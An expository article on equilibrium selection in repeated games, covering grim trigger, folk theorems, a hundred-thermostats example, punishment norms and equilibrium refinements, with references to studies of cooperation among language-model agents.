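# Equilibrium selection when enforcement makes many outcomes stable

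## What goes wrong when a mechanism makes cooperation stable?

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no player has a reason to abandon alone. Many games have several equilibria, and equilibrium selection is the process or criterion that determines which one the players reach. Selection matters most when players can punish one another. An enforcement mechanism is any arrangement that makes a player's later payoff depend on earlier conduct or on a commitment, such as repeated meetings with the same partner, a fine, a reputation, a contract or a mediator. These mechanisms can make cooperation stable among players who care only about their own payoffs. The same theory explains how they can also sustain a feud or a wasteful custom.

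### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is enough to show the problem. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how language models behave in such games, uses these same payoffs and explains that a player who cooperates gives up 1 unit to give the other player 2. A player therefore gets 1 unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

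In a single round, a strategy is a choice of action, or a probability for each action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If u_i is player i's payoff, s_i that player's strategy and s_−i the strategies of everyone else, this means that u_i(s_i, s_−i) ≥ u_i(s_i′, s_−i) for every player i and every alternative s_i′. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, since switching to defection raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3. Yet both players are better off under mutual cooperation, so it Pareto-dominates mutual defection, which means that it leaves nobody worse off and at least one player better off.

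The single round has a poor outcome for the players, but it poses no selection problem because it has only one equilibrium. An equilibrium is bad in the technical sense when every player would be better off in another equilibrium of the same game.

The dilemma also limits how severe punishment can be, because a player who defects always gets at least 1. This is the player's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can impose on a player who responds as well as possible. Player 2's harshest action is to defect, and player 1's best response is to defect too, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1.

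### What repetition adds

Suppose the same two players face the dilemma repeatedly, and each sees what the other did. In this repeated game, a strategy covers much more than a single choice of action. The online explainer *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* describes it as a complete contingency plan, with an instruction for every possible history, including histories that never happen. Before the fourth round, there are 64 possible histories. A plan can therefore include "defect if the other player has ever defected" from the start, even if the other player never defects. The Nash test compares these whole plans.

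The players must not know which round is the last. If both know that the game stops after round ten, nothing they do in round ten can affect the future, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can then affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists usually avoid this by giving the game no fixed end and discounting future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the probability that play continues. At δ = 0.8, a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The general formula is 1/(1 − δ).

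Now take the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, and defect ever after. If both players follow it, each gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ). A player who breaks ranks gets 3 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation survives the temptation when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 7, so the threat deters defection. At δ = 0.3, cooperating yields about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4, so the threat is too weak. Waiting to defect does not help, since the comparison is the same in every round. A harsher threat could not lower the threshold, because grim trigger already holds the defector to the minmax payoff.

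A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that players would not want to carry out, though. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every possible history onwards. Grim trigger is subgame perfect because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that the better-known strategy tit for tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move, does not meet it. Suppose player 1 defects once in the game above. If both players then stick to tit for tat, they take turns exploiting each other, and player 2 receives 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. If player 2 instead cooperated rather than punishing the defection, it would get 2 in every round, which is worth more at any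 δ above 1/2 (10 against about 8.3 at δ = 0.8).

### What repetition leaves in place

If one player always defects, whatever has happened, cooperating in any round lowers the other's payoff by 1 and changes nothing afterwards, so the other's best reply is also to always defect. This holds at every δ and after every history, so two players who always defect are in a subgame perfect equilibrium, however patient they are. In their course slides *Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham state the general rule that repeating a Nash equilibrium of the single round is always subgame perfect.

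So when δ is at least 1/2, the repeated dilemma has at least two equilibria. At δ = 0.8, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each player and mutual defection is worth 5. Repetition has added a good outcome without removing the bad one, so mutual defection, previously the only equilibrium, is now a bad equilibrium in the technical sense.

Other mechanisms have the same gap. Tewolde and colleagues study four of them:

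- repetition with the same partner;
- reputation, where partners change but can see each other's record;
- mediation, where a third party acts for whoever delegates to it;
- contracts, where players agree on payments that depend on their actions.

They prove that under each mechanism the players can reach mutual cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round has to be high enough, and reputation also requires records that cover the partners' past partners. The proofs all adapt grim trigger. The mediator, for instance, cooperates on everyone's behalf if everyone delegates, and otherwise defects on behalf of those who delegated. But the theorem does not exclude bad equilibria, and they note that one always remains, in which everybody defects unconditionally and rejects any contract.

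### Possible and likely

Cooperation can be stable because players who expect each other to follow grim trigger have no incentive to stop cooperating. To show that cooperation will occur, we also need to explain why a player would expect grim trigger from a stranger rather than plain defection. The equilibrium conditions don't explain this. A commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* regards the folk theorems, the general results on what repetition can sustain, as neutral between good and bad outcomes, writing that they "say lots of equilibria exist, but not which ones are going to happen".

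Experiments support this distinction. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette had people play repeated dilemmas and found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. Being a possible equilibrium is thus necessary for cooperation to last, but not sufficient. Their survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), reports more cooperation where theory allows it, but that alone does not lead most people to cooperate. Uncertainty about what the partner will do also matters. One attempt to capture it is risk dominance, which selects the strategy that is the better reply when the partner seems equally likely to play either one.

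Language models show a similar spread. Tewolde and colleagues paired six of them in every combination on the dilemma with the payoffs above, using δ = 0.8 for the repeated versions. The average payoff was 1.10 with no mechanism, 1.36 with the fuller reputation record, 1.77 with repetition and 1.84 with contracts. All three mechanisms have an equilibrium with a payoff of 2, so the theory doesn't explain why reputation did so much worse than contracts.

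A proof that players will reach an equilibrium can leave open which one they reach. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that learn their opponents' strategies from past play and come to respond almost optimally to them. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, such agents eventually behave much as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, and treats the lack of such convergence as a "game-theoretic failure". By this standard, however, two agents that defect forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have succeeded. Kang also proves that more short-sighted agents, which predict only the opponent's next move and reply to it, converge to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma can only be mutual defection.

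### Three ways to lose cooperation

Players may fail to cooperate even when cooperation could be stable, for at least three reasons. They may have settled on a bad equilibrium. They may have aimed at different good equilibria and punished each other for the mismatch. Or an error may have triggered a punishment that was meant only as a threat. These failures can look much the same in the record of play, with two players defecting round after round, but they need very different remedies.

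**Players can settle on a bad equilibrium.** If two players each expect the other to always defect, both defect. At a discount factor of δ = 0.8, each earns 5 instead of the 10 they could each earn by cooperating, and neither can earn more by changing only their own strategy.

In this example, both players forecast correctly and reply optimally, so better reasoning by one player would not help; their expectations have to change together. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several experiments in which standard learning algorithms ended in mutual defection in repeated games, even though better equilibria existed.

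Players can miscoordinate when they follow different plans for cooperation. Suppose player 1 follows a plan in which both cooperate, except that player 1 alone may defect every fourth round, while player 2 follows a plan that gives this exception to player 2 instead. In round four both defect, and each sees the other's defection as a violation. Under grim trigger, both then defect in every later round.

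Either plan would have worked if both players had followed it. At δ = 0.8, each plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium that gives the privileged player about 10.9 and the other about 8.3. The clash leaves both with about 7.4, less than either would have got by accepting the other's plan. This is miscoordination, in which the players follow parts of different equilibria and their joint play is not an equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that this can happen when each player picks an equilibrium slightly better for itself.

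Cooperation can break down even when the players aren't greedy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. The unequal option has the larger total, while the equal one is better for whoever comes off worse, so players with different but impartial ideas of fairness can prefer different options. When agents that had trained separately were paired, they typically still cooperated in games with one obvious cooperative outcome. Cooperation broke down badly in games like this one if the agents had learned to pursue different ideas of fairness. In a more complex game, where the agents collect coins on a grid, some agents mistook their counterpart's fair-minded moves for defection and punished them.

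Stastny and colleagues then tried agents that, before punishing, check whether the other side is merely following a different norm and may change their own. In the simple game, these agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable norm in common. But an agent that accepts either norm ends up following whichever one a stubborn counterpart insists on.

**A mistake can trigger permanent punishment.** Suppose both players follow grim trigger and one defects by mistake in round ten. From round eleven on, each gets 1 per round instead of 2.

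Here the players agreed on a good equilibrium and reached it, but it could last only if nobody ever defected by mistake. Even a small error rate can end cooperation. If each of two players defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance that cooperation lasts fifty rounds is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. A commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”* raises this objection to the grim strategy and suggests that a milder punishment with some mercy works better when players make mistakes.

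In the dilemma, two rounds of mutual defection are enough punishment to deter a deliberate defector at δ = 0.8. A defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 in each round of punishment. One round is too little, since the discounted loss is only 0.8, but two rounds bring it to 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. If the players then go back to cooperating, a single slip leads to only two rounds of mutual defection, whereas under grim trigger it would end cooperation for the rest of the game.

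## Why can the same threats sustain almost any outcome?

Grim trigger deters defection because a defector gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every later round. The same kind of threat can sustain almost any other plan, provided that each player does better by following the plan than by being punished for abandoning it. The folk theorems make this precise. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, well before anyone published a proof.

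### What the folk theorem says

Multiplying a player's discounted total in the repeated game by 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, converts it into an average payoff per round. A player who receives 2 in every round then has an average payoff of 2, whatever the value of δ.

The theorem puts two conditions on the players' average payoffs. The first is that they must be feasible, meaning that some mixture of the single round's outcomes produces them. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, averages of 2.4 for player 1 and 1.2 for player 2 are feasible because they result when player 1 defects in two rounds out of five and player 2 always cooperates. An average of 4 is not feasible, because no outcome gives either player more than 3.

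Each player must also get more than their minmax payoff, which is 1 in the dilemma. No equilibrium can give a player less than that.

The theorem then states that if the players are patient enough, any payoffs that meet both conditions are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof builds the equilibrium directly:

1. Choose a sequence of actions that produces the target payoffs, such as a cycle that repeats.
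2. Have every player follow the sequence for as long as the others do. If one player departs from it, the others switch for good to the actions that hold that player to the minmax payoff.
3. Compare the two courses open to a player. Departing brings, at best, the highest payoff in the single round, once, and the minmax payoff ever after. Following the sequence brings the target payoff.
4. Let δ approach 1. The weight of the one good round shrinks towards zero, while the loss in all the later rounds remains.

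If the target gives a player the same payoff v in every round, b is the best that the player can get by departing and m is the minmax payoff, following the plan is optimal when

v ≥ (1 − δ)b + δm, or δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m).

For mutual cooperation this gives (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger.

The proof does not require the plan to be fair or efficient. The lopsided arrangement above, in which player 1 gets twice as much as player 2, is stable for patient players because player 2's 1.2 is still more than 1. A custom of cooperating only in every tenth round can also be stable, though it gives each player an average of only about 1.1. A player who defects in the tenth round gains 1 at once and loses 1 in every tenth round after that, so the custom holds if δ^10 ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.93. This takes far more patience than full cooperation does, because the reward comes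 only once every ten rounds.

### Punishments that players would carry out

The basic theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, not a subgame perfect one. Holding a player to the minmax payoff can also lower the punishers' own payoffs, so they may prefer not to carry out the threat. Later versions of the theorem use punishments that players are willing to carry out.

James Friedman's 1971 version uses the simplest credible threat, a permanent return to a single-round equilibrium after a violation. Grim trigger is one such threat, and the others are credible for the same reason. Relying on these threats makes the theorem narrower, because it covers only outcomes that every player prefers to some single-round equilibrium. This restriction has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives both players their minmax payoffs. In other games, the other players can hold a player's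 payoff well below what that player gets in any single-round equilibrium, and Friedman's theorem does not cover outcomes with payoffs between those two levels.

Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin closed most of that gap in 1986. In their construction, the other players hold a violator to the minmax payoff for a limited number of rounds, long enough to wipe out the gain from the violation. Play then moves to a new path that gives everyone except the violator a small permanent bonus. A player who shirks during the punishment loses the bonus and becomes the next target, so a patient player will punish even when doing so temporarily lowers their own payoff.

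With three or more players, the bonus requires some independence between the players' payoffs. It must be possible to reward one punisher without rewarding the violator too. Fudenberg and Maskin secure this with a dimension condition: the set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. (With two players they need no such condition, because the two can punish each other at the same time and then go back to the original plan.)

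Their counterexample shows what can happen otherwise. Three players each choose one of two options, and everyone gets 1 if all three match and 0 if they don't. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different options. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4. However the three plan to randomise, at least one could create a match with probability 1/4 or more. All three always receive the same payoff, so the group cannot compensate one player for passing up the match while it punishes another.

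Dilip Abreu showed in 1988 that such threats can follow simple rules. A simple penal code consists of one path that the players are supposed to follow and one punishment path for each player. If a player departs from any path, including their own punishment or someone else's, that player's punishment starts from the beginning. Abreu proved that these codes can support every outcome that any subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomising) can support. The punishment doesn't have to fit the offence, and the code needs no separate rules for players who refuse to punish, or for players who refuse to punish them.

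### A hundred thermostats

A thought experiment that circulated online in 2023 shows how bad the resulting equilibrium can be. A hundred people are locked in a hot place, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred dials, and each person's payoff is minus the temperature. In a single round, everyone chooses 30 because lowering a dial always lowers the temperature, and this is the best outcome for everyone.

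Suppose the game repeats and everyone always sets their dial to a prescribed level. That level is 99, unless someone set a dial below the prescribed level in the previous round, in which case it is 100. Since everyone follows the rule, the temperature is 99 in every round.

Friedman's theorem cannot produce this outcome, because the single-round equilibrium is the best outcome for everyone, so the threat of returning to it would deter nobody. Fudenberg and Maskin's dimension condition also fails, because all hundred players share the same payoff. But the rule is a simple penal code with the same punishment path for every player, and we can check it directly. In a discounted game like this one, a set of strategies is subgame perfect if no player can ever gain by deviating for one round and then returning to the rule. We therefore have two cases to check, one for each level the rule prescribes.

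| Prescribed level | Temperatures if the player obeys | Temperatures if the player sets 30 | Obeying is optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 99 now, 99 next | 98.31 now, 100 next | δ ≥ 0.69 |
| 100 | 100 now, 99 next | 99.3 now, 100 next | δ ≥ 0.70 |

At 99, a player who deviates alone lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees for one round and then suffers an extra degree in the next. At 100, a player who refuses to join in the punishment gets 0.7 degrees of relief but causes another round at 100 instead of 99. Smaller deviations trigger the same penalty for less relief. So if δ is at least 0.7, following the rule is optimal in both cases, and the rule is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

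The second row of the table shows why players would turn their dials up to punish someone for making the place cooler, which most people doubt at first. Each player turns the dial to 100 because the other ninety-nine will do so, and because holding out would prolong the heat. The players don't need to resent the rebel or think the rule sensible. They don't even need to know who rebelled, since they can see from the thermometer that somebody did.

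A stubborn player who keeps the dial at 30 for ever, hoping that the others will see sense, gets 98.31 once and 99.3 from then on. That is worse than 99. The plan works only if other players change their strategies in response. (Two players who rebelled together and held out would do better than by obeying, but the Nash test considers one player at a time.)

The threat of 100 is credible because the punishment lasts only one round. Each player's minmax payoff corresponds to a temperature of 99.3, since choosing 30 in every round keeps the temperature at or below that level. Under the rule "99 until someone goes lower, then 100 for good", players in the punishment phase would have nothing left to lose, so each would turn the dial down to 30. With a one-round punishment, the average temperature from the start of the punishment, including the return to 99, is 100 − δ. That is exactly 99.3 at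 δ = 0.7 and lower for more patient players, who therefore do better by going through with the punishment than by holding out.

The same threat can sustain temperatures other than 99, and milder ones are much easier to sustain. If the normal level is T and the punishment is still one round at 100, obedience is optimal when the discount factor δ ≥ 0.7/(100 − T). A rule of 99.2 needs a discount factor of 0.875. A rule of 80 needs only 0.035, so even players who barely care about the future could be stuck there. The requirement is lower because a round at 100 is now 20 degrees worse than normal, while a lone player can still change the temperature by at most 0.7 degrees.

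The highest temperature that threats can sustain also depends on the size of the group. With n players, one person can always keep the temperature at or below 100 − 70/n, so two people could never hold each other above 65 degrees on average, and ten could not hold anyone above 93. The hundred players can reach 99 because each controls so little of the outcome.

The prisoners could be stuck at 99 degrees even if the penalties deterred no one. It is fair to criticize the numbers because nobody can feel the difference between 99 and 99.3 degrees. But if every temperature above 60 were equally unbearable, a lone prisoner at 99 would gain nothing by turning the dial down, and everyone choosing 99 would be an equilibrium even without a punishment.

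As with grim trigger, the equilibrium conditions don't explain why the players would expect one another to follow this rule. For example, if the place had once been freezing, a rule against low dial settings would have made sense, and the penalties could have kept it going after the weather changed.

### Does a harsher punishment add only bad outcomes?

The thermostat game might suggest that giving players a new way to hurt each other can only make things worse. The new threat lowers their minmax payoffs, so the folk theorem allows a larger number of bad outcomes, and it already allowed the good ones.

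We can test this in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player can also choose to punish. Compared with defecting, punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by 1 and the other player's by 3. Someone who defects against a punisher gets −2, someone who cooperates gets −3, and two players who punish each other get −3 each. Defection is still the best action in a single round, whatever the other player does, but the minmax payoff has dropped from 1 to −2.

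Now let the players cooperate under the threat of permanent punishment. A defector gets 3 once and then at most −2 in every round, so cooperation is optimal when

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/5.

The old threshold was 1/2, so grim trigger was too weak to sustain cooperation at δ = 0.3. With the new option, the players can sustain it. The option therefore adds a good equilibrium, at least for moderately patient players.

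This threat need not be credible, because punishing a defector forever gives the punisher 0 in every round, while defecting would give 1. A rule like the one in the thermostat game fixes this. After any violation, both players punish each other for one round and then return to cooperating; if either fails to punish, they repeat the punishment round. A player who defects in a cooperation round or a punishment round gains 1 in that round but gets −3 instead of 2 in the next. The rule is therefore subgame perfect when 5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/5, which is the same threshold as for the original threat.

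The pessimistic claim is much closer to the truth for very patient players. They could already sustain cooperation without the new option, and every outcome it adds gives at least one of them an average of 1 or less. In one added outcome, the players punish each other in two rounds out of three and defect in the third, for an average of about −1.67 each. Average payoffs can fall almost to −2. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for two players shows that these outcomes are also subgame perfect if the players are patient enough.

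Punishment can also sustain tribute, in which player 1 always defects, player 2 always cooperates, and player 1 punishes if player 2 ever stops. Player 2 gets 0 in every round, less than they could have secured in the original dilemma by always defecting. But stopping would bring 1 once and −2 in every later round, so if the punishment is permanent, player 2 keeps cooperating when δ is at least 1/3. This is not a bad equilibrium in the technical sense, because player 1 gets 3 in every round, the highest payoff in the game.

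A harsher punishment lowers the patience that cooperation requires, but it also widens the range of outcomes that patient players can be stuck with. Which effect matters more depends on the players' discount factor, δ, and on which equilibrium they reach. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout.

### Punishing the people who don't punish

The folk theorems assume that players calculate the consequences of every plan. Much the same result appears in evolutionary models, where nobody calculates and strategies spread when they do well. Its best-known statement is the title of Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

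Boyd and Richerson were trying to explain how cooperation could evolve in groups too large for ordinary reciprocity. People who respond to a defector by no longer cooperating also hurt the other cooperators. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note in *Why People Punish Defectors* that models in which people respond this way predict little cooperation in groups of more than about ten, unless the members are close relatives. Boyd and Richerson instead let individuals penalize only the defectors. Group members first choose whether to cooperate and then whether to punish, and they may meet again.

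The model has two quite different outcomes, depending on whom the punishers target. If they punish only defectors, they can persist only when an individual punisher's share of the benefit from making the others cooperate exceeds what it loses by punishing them. Even then, they share the population with reluctant types, who cooperate only after a penalty, and sometimes with easy-going types, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others. Henrich and Boyd summarise the result by saying that punishment can spread at first but never beyond a modest frequency.

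Boyd and Richerson then consider strategies they call moralistic, which cooperate, punish defectors and also punish anyone who fails to punish a defector. If punishment is severe enough, a population of moralists is evolutionarily stable, which means that rare individuals who behave differently do worse and cannot spread. Moralists punish to avoid being punished themselves, so they no longer need a private return from the behaviour they enforce. They can therefore stabilise any behaviour that is less harmful to an individual than the penalty for omitting it, whether or not the group gains from it, which is what "anything else" in the paper's title refers to.

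The payoffs in Henrich and Boyd's later model make the reason easy to see. A group has N members. Cooperating costs C and creates a benefit B that the whole group shares. Each punisher imposes a loss ρ on a defector, at a cost φ to the punisher. People who intend to cooperate or to punish fail by mistake with a small probability e. If a fraction p of the population punishes defectors, cooperating pays better than defecting when

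N × p × (1 − e) × ρ > C.

B does not appear in the inequality because cooperators and defectors receive the same share of B. The inequality would be the same if B were zero or if the behaviour harmed the group.

Suppose that in a group of 50, the behaviour lowers a person's payoff by 10, each penalty lowers the target's payoff by 2 and the punisher's by 1, and people make mistakes 1% of the time. If everyone punishes, someone who skips the behaviour gains 10 and loses about 99. People would still be better off conforming if only 11% of the group punished. The same calculation applies whether the group is maintaining an irrigation channel or spending every tenth day carrying stones up a hill and down again.

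A free rider can still conform and leave the punishing to others. This second-order free riding is easy to deter when nearly everyone conforms, because there is little to punish. With the numbers above, punishing defectors lowers each person's payoff by only about 0.5 per interaction, compared with 10 for the behaviour itself. Punishing those who failed to punish lowers it by about 0.2, because this is needed only when one person's mistake follows another's. Henrich and Boyd show that the loss keeps shrinking at each further level of punishment.

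It never quite reaches zero, though, and in a model with a fixed number of levels nobody punishes those who shirk at the last one. Making the levels infinite solves the problem on paper. Henrich and Boyd accept that logic but find it unrealistic, calling it a "mathematical trick", and ask whether people really punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on without end. (Their own answer is that a slight tendency to copy the majority is enough to hold the last level in place.)

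The doubt is reasonable if each level of punishment needs its own rule, but it has less force against a rule like the one in the thermostat game. The prisoners there only check whether anyone set the dial below the prescribed level, so one instruction covers an original offence, a refusal to punish it and a refusal to punish that refusal. People could plausibly follow a norm of that form, such as "treat anyone who broke the rules last time as an outsider, and count failing to do so as breaking the rules". But it requires everyone to know who complied, including with the duty to punish, which is a lot to keep track of in a large group.

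Harmful norms can also be stable without punishment in these models. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) combines cultural transmission with people's tendency to move towards norms with higher payoffs, and finds that norms can be stable even if they lower payoffs for both the individual and the group.

A norm can also be stable even if it could not have started from nothing. Suppose nobody in the group of 50 carries stones or punishes others for not carrying them. A newcomer who carries stones loses 10 and gains nothing, and a newcomer who punishes everyone else for not carrying them loses about 50. The group is therefore as stable without the custom as with it, and the same is true if the custom is maintaining the irrigation channel.

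## Can stricter definitions of equilibrium rule out the bad outcomes?

The hundred prisoners stay at 99 degrees because nobody gains by rebelling alone. Game theorists have proposed stricter definitions of equilibrium, called refinements, that exclude some outcomes the folk theorems allow. Each refinement relies on an assumption about the players, such as that they can talk to one another or move in turn. It can rule out a bad outcome only among players who fit that assumption.

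### Rebelling together

Suppose two prisoners agree to turn their dials down to 30 and leave them there. The temperature falls to 97.62 in the first round, while the other 98 dials are still at 99. If the others then choose 100 forever, the temperature rises to 98.6 and stays there. The two are better off in every round than they were at 99, however patient they are.

In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a definition that takes such agreements into account. In a strong equilibrium, no group of any size can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together. The 99-degree rule fails this test because the pair can do this. Every other rule that keeps the place above 30 degrees fails too, because all hundred prisoners could agree to choose 30.

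But more prisoners must rebel when the rule is milder. If m prisoners keep their dials at 30 and the rest choose 100 forever, the temperature is 100 − 0.7m. Under a rule of T degrees, the rebels are better off in the long run only if m is greater than (100 − T)/0.7.

| Normal temperature | Smallest rebellion that pays in the long run |
|---|---|
| 99 | 2 |
| 98 | 3 |
| 90 | 15 |
| 80 | 29 |
| 60 | 58 |

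The online post *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* points out another weakness of the original rule. If one prisoner always sets the dial to 30, the prescribed level is 100 in every later round, whatever the others do. The others then face no further penalty for disobeying, so each does better by choosing 30 too. The post suggests a lower normal level and a penalty that grows with the number of rebels. For example, the level could be 89, plus one degree for every prisoner who disobeyed in the previous round, up to 100. Ten committed rebels would raise it to 99 and an eleventh would raise it to 100, so the remaining prisoners would have a reason to obey if their discount factor was at least about 0.78.

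Strong equilibrium rules out the bad outcomes here, but many games have no strong equilibrium. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has none, because both players gain by switching together from mutual defection to cooperation, and either player gains by defecting alone from mutual cooperation. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider the requirement too strong, since an agreement has to withstand even deviations that the deviating players would not stick to.

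Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) introduced in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considers only self-enforcing deviations, meaning those in which no smaller group of the deviators would break the new agreement. It is meant for players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Mutual defection passes this test in the single-round dilemma because either player would break a joint promise to cooperate. But the pair's rebellion against the 99-degree rule is self-enforcing. As long as one rebel's dial stays at 30, the penalty continues whatever the other does, so the other's best choice is also 30.

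In *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019), Ali and Liu apply a similar idea to games without a fixed end. In their perfect coalitional equilibrium, no group can gain by deviating together after any history, given how play would continue. They prove that if the players' interests are fully aligned, only the efficient outcome survives.

The thermostat game shows why. Let u be everyone's payoff when all the dials are at 30, and let w be the lowest average payoff in any equilibrium of this kind. The whole group could choose 30 for one round and then face, at worst, an average of w. For the group not to gain from doing so, we need

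w ≥ (1 − δ)u + δw, which simplifies to w ≥ u.

Even the worst such equilibrium therefore has a temperature of 30.

The argument fails once interests differ, because deterring one member of each group is then enough. Ali and Liu illustrate this with three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, who decide each month which two of them will share a room. Whoever is left out gets 1. Ann gets 3 from living with Bella and 2 from living with Carol, Bella gets 3 with Carol and 2 with Ann, and Carol gets 3 with Ann and 2 with Bella.

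If Ann and Bella share, Bella and Carol would both prefer to move in together. But suppose everyone expects that Ann and Carol would then share from the next month on. Bella would get 3 for one month and 1 every month after that, instead of 2 every month, so she refuses if δ is at least 1/2. The same kind of threat protects the other two pairings.

Ali and Liu find that when players are patient and face threats like these, joint deviations rule out almost none of the folk theorem's outcomes unless some group's interests are very closely aligned. Their later note, *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium* (2026), shows that Abreu's simple penal codes still work. After a group deviates, play switches to the punishment path of a member who would lose by the deviation. A group is much harder to break up if it can secretly compensate the member under threat.

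### Calling off the punishment

Grim trigger typically fails Ali and Liu's test because its punishment hurts both players equally and both would like to end it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, base a separate refinement on this observation. They argue that after one player defects, the other might suggest overlooking it and going on as before. If both expect to agree to that, the threat of permanent defection no longer deters anyone.

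A subgame perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation it prescribes after one history is worse for everyone than a continuation it prescribes after another. Grim trigger fails this test in the running dilemma because it gives both players an average payoff of 2 after some histories and 1 after others. Bernheim and Ray proposed the same condition independently in 1989.

The condition works well in the thermostat game. Since all hundred prisoners have the same payoff, a punishment that is worse for one is worse for all, and they would agree to skip it. A plan that meets the condition must therefore lead to the same average temperature after every history. Disobedience then has no consequences, so everyone chooses 30.

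The same reasoning can also rule out good outcomes. Ray's (2006) lecture notes, also titled *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, describe a game that two players play twice. It has two single-round equilibria, one giving each player 3 and the other giving each 1. A third outcome gives each player 4, but either could get 5 by departing from it. The players can reach 4 in the first round by agreeing to follow it with 3 if both comply and with 1 if either cheats, provided that δ is at least 1/2. If they can talk again before the second round, they will agree on 3 even after someone cheats, so the threat of 1 no longer deters cheating and they can't reach 4.

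Joseph Farrell conjectured in 1983 that the same would happen in the prisoner's dilemma, leaving only permanent mutual defection. Eric van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) with a punishment that benefits the punisher. After a defection, the offender has to cooperate while the other player defects. Then both go back to cooperating.

In the running dilemma, one round of penance is enough to deter defection. At δ = 0.8, it leaves the offender with a total of 8 from that round on and the victim with 11, compared with 10 each under uninterrupted cooperation, so the victim has no reason to call off the punishment. The original defection gains 1 at once and loses 2 in the next round. An offender who defects again instead of doing penance gets 1 rather than 0, but still has to do penance in the next round and loses 2 there. The threat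 therefore deters both defections when 2δ ≥ 1, which gives the same threshold as grim trigger, 1/2. Penance also does less harm than grim trigger after an honest mistake, since cooperation resumes after one round.

Van Damme's result shows that cooperation can pass the weak test, but nearly every other outcome can too. Farrell and Maskin's general theorem implies that patient players in the dilemma can use such punishments to sustain every feasible pair of payoffs above the minmax payoff, including the pair produced by the custom of cooperating only in every tenth round. Permanent mutual defection also passes because it has only one continuation, which cannot be worse than any other, as Ray shows using a dilemma with the same payoffs. The weak test therefore rejects grim trigger but accepts the bad equilibrium that grim trigger was supposed to improve on.

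Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, in which no continuation may be worse for both players than any other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. For patient players in the dilemma, this rules out permanent defection and every other inefficient outcome. Many efficient outcomes remain, including the lopsided arrangement that gives player 1 an average of 2.4 and player 2 an average of 1.2.

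Outside the prisoner's dilemma, the strong version can rule out every equilibrium, as Farrell and Maskin find for two patient firms that compete by undercutting each other's prices. Under the weak version, the same firms can share the full monopoly profit, but only if each gets at least about 32% of it.

In some games, every punishment also hurts the punisher. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win is worth 1 and a loss or a draw is worth 0. Playing at random gives each player an average of 1/3, while taking turns to win would give each 1/2. But however one player punishes the other, the offender has a reply that gives him at least as much as the punisher gets. Farrell and Maskin show that only the payoffs of 1/3 are weakly renegotiation-proof. This game is exceptional, because for almost all payoffs patient players have at least one efficient equilibrium that is weakly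 renegotiation-proof.

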